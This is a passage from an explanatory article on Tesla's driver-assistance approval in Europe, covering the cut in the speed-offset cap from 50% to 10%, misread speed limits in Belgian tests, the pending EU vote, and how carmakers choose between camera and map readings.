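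Germany negotiated a compromise, and on 6 October its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla would limit the offset to 10%. He promised to support quick approval across the EU. Germany had also objected to the name Full Self-Driving, which its transport ministry considered somewhat misleading.

RDW approved the changes on 3 November. The maximum offset fell from 50% to 10%, and the offset now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Other speed-related functions are off by default, but RDW did not specify which, so it is unclear whether they include matching the speed of traffic. The system's new name is Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW called the changes minor and reported no adverse effect on how the car drives.

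Tesla Mag's French translation of the notice gives the offset as a percentage of the limit "in force", but the car can only apply a percentage to the limit it has determined. Traficom describes the earlier 50% as a margin above the detected limit. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, which summarises a report by Electrek, describes the new 10% the same way. The table shows the highest speed each setting permits, in km/h.

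| Limit in force | Limit the car has determined | No offset | 10% offset | 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 66 | 90 |

When the car reads the sign correctly, the cap cuts the possible excess in a 30 km/h zone from 15 to 3 km/h. If the car registers the limit as 50 instead of 30, it may still travel at 55, or at 50 if the driver has never set an offset. Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026) makes the same point about misread signs, outdated maps and temporary limits. Sweden's stricter demand to remove the offset would not have solved this problem either, because the car would still use the wrong limit of 50.

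Johanna.be had turned off the offset for its tests in Brussels, so the speeding it recorded had other causes, and the new cap would not have prevented it.

The last row of the table shows that the new cap can hold a car below the speed limit. A car that reads 60 on an 80 km/h road now stays at 66 until the driver presses the accelerator, whereas under the old setting it could still reach 80 by itself. This is a small loss compared with the deliberate speeding that the old setting allowed.

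Tesla Mag calculates that the cap lowers the highest speed on a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit from 195 to 143 km/h, and calls the old figure theoretical. The real difference on motorways may be smaller. Traficom reports that on Finnish motorways the system cannot exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h, in line with UN Regulation 171. The cap probably matters most on slower roads, where the national maximum gives no protection.

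The change limits the consequences of a misread sign but does not improve the reading or add a check. Negotiators may have settled on it partly because an authority can verify an offset in the car's settings, but must drive many real streets to find out how often the car has the wrong limit.

### How the authorities answered the Belgian findings

RDW told Reuters that it had received Johanna.be's report and would consider it in its monitoring, according to Claims Journal. It added that conclusions about a vehicle system require a thorough evaluation. The Flemish transport ministry had approved the system in Belgium. Xavier Lesenne, the ministry's spokesperson, called it "a learning system" that adapts over time and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

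A car that misreads a sign will not necessarily read it correctly the next time it drives down the same street, though future software may well be better. TechCentral.ie reports that in Europe an authority tests every Tesla update before release. If the fault in the 30 zones lies in the software, owners will have to wait for an update to pass that test.

Tesla did not comment on the Belgian report. Earlier in September it had released a study concluding that cars with the system drive at the speed of surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. Even if that is right, matching other drivers is a different standard from keeping to the limit, and it is little evidence of whether the display is correct.

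RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is an average of 600 km per car, and RDW did not define a relevant incident, so the figure is weak evidence about wrong speed limits.

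RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. Monthly reports could help with misread speed limits if they cover such errors, but RDW has not published their contents.

A few days after the approval, ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked whether RDW had tested the system in other member states and how it had verified equal safety on different roads. This matters for the Belgian result because signs and the rules for when a limit ends differ between countries. RDW's June explanation cites data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe but gives no breakdown by country.

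On 16 November, according to Playtech, RDW approved further changes to the warnings for inattentive drivers.

### The vote in the EU

EU approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. By late November, the Netherlands had issued its approval and eleven other countries had accepted it. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that these twelve countries represent 28.6% of the EU's population. Adding Germany would bring the share to 47.1%, and adding France as well would bring it to 62.4%, still below the 65% threshold. A country that permits the system at home can still vote against EU approval.

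TechCentral.ie reports that France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag wrote in late November that the French government had not made its position public.

The responsible committee discussed the system on 30 June and 6 October without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), a Reuters report, says the next meeting is on 15 December and the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described the vote only as a possibility.

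If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end, according to the Danish road authority, as cited by TechCentral.ie. If the EU approves it, Traficom expects the Commission to adapt the general rules over about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same technology. A car that adjusts its speed to the traffic when its reading of the limit is uncertain could then become an accepted design across the industry.

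### How carmakers choose between camera and map

The Brussels errors may have arisen when the software chose between two sources. Valeo's Hana Stolařová told Auto.cz that each carmaker decides which source gets more weight. Two cars with the same camera and recognition software could therefore show different limits on the same road.

A car that always favours the map ignores temporary limits at roadworks, while one that always favours the camera accepts misreadings such as the 100 that Valeo's test car read from the side of a bus. The choice between them therefore has to depend on how plausible each reading is.

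The EU's principle that an actual numerical sign takes precedence pushes manufacturers to rely on the camera. They still decide when a reading is credible and how long to keep it, and Mazda and Toyota have different rules for this.

The division of work between supplier and carmaker also affects who can correct an error. A supplier can train the software to recognise a sign, but if the carmaker has set it to favour an outdated map, better recognition will not change the display. The carmaker would have to change the rule or the map.

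### Corrections after particular errors

When sign recognition first went on sale, cars often read 80 or other numbers off stickers on trucks and buses. Auto.cz reports that this now rarely happens, which suggests that developers have improved either the recognition or the filtering. The bus on the magazine's drive with Valeo was an exception, and Stolařová could not explain the error at first. Back at the company's site, she worked on her laptop for a while, and the error did not recur on a second drive.

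This shows how quickly a developer with access to the software can respond. It is weak evidence that the correction works in general, because one more drive cannot show whether other stickers still cause errors or whether the change made the system miss genuine signs. The car was also a test car, whereas customers get a correction only when the carmaker releases it and their cars receive the update.

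Volvo's cars also misread Sweden's redrawn warning sign, but this was easier to fix because Valeo's developers only had to add the new picture to the database. A map of speed limits would not have helped, because the error was about what a warning sign looked like.

Engineers noticed the misreading of the 100 on the bus at once because a speed limit of 100 was absurd in a town. A reading of 50 in a 30 zone is less noticeable, so developers who rely on complaints and test drives will tend to hear about the most obvious errors first.

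A change in the law can make an incorrect speed-limit display correct. In Slovakia, a junction currently ends a posted speed limit, but from 1 April 2029 it no longer will. Cars that wrongly keep displaying the limit after a junction today will then be correct without an update, while those that follow the current rule will need one.
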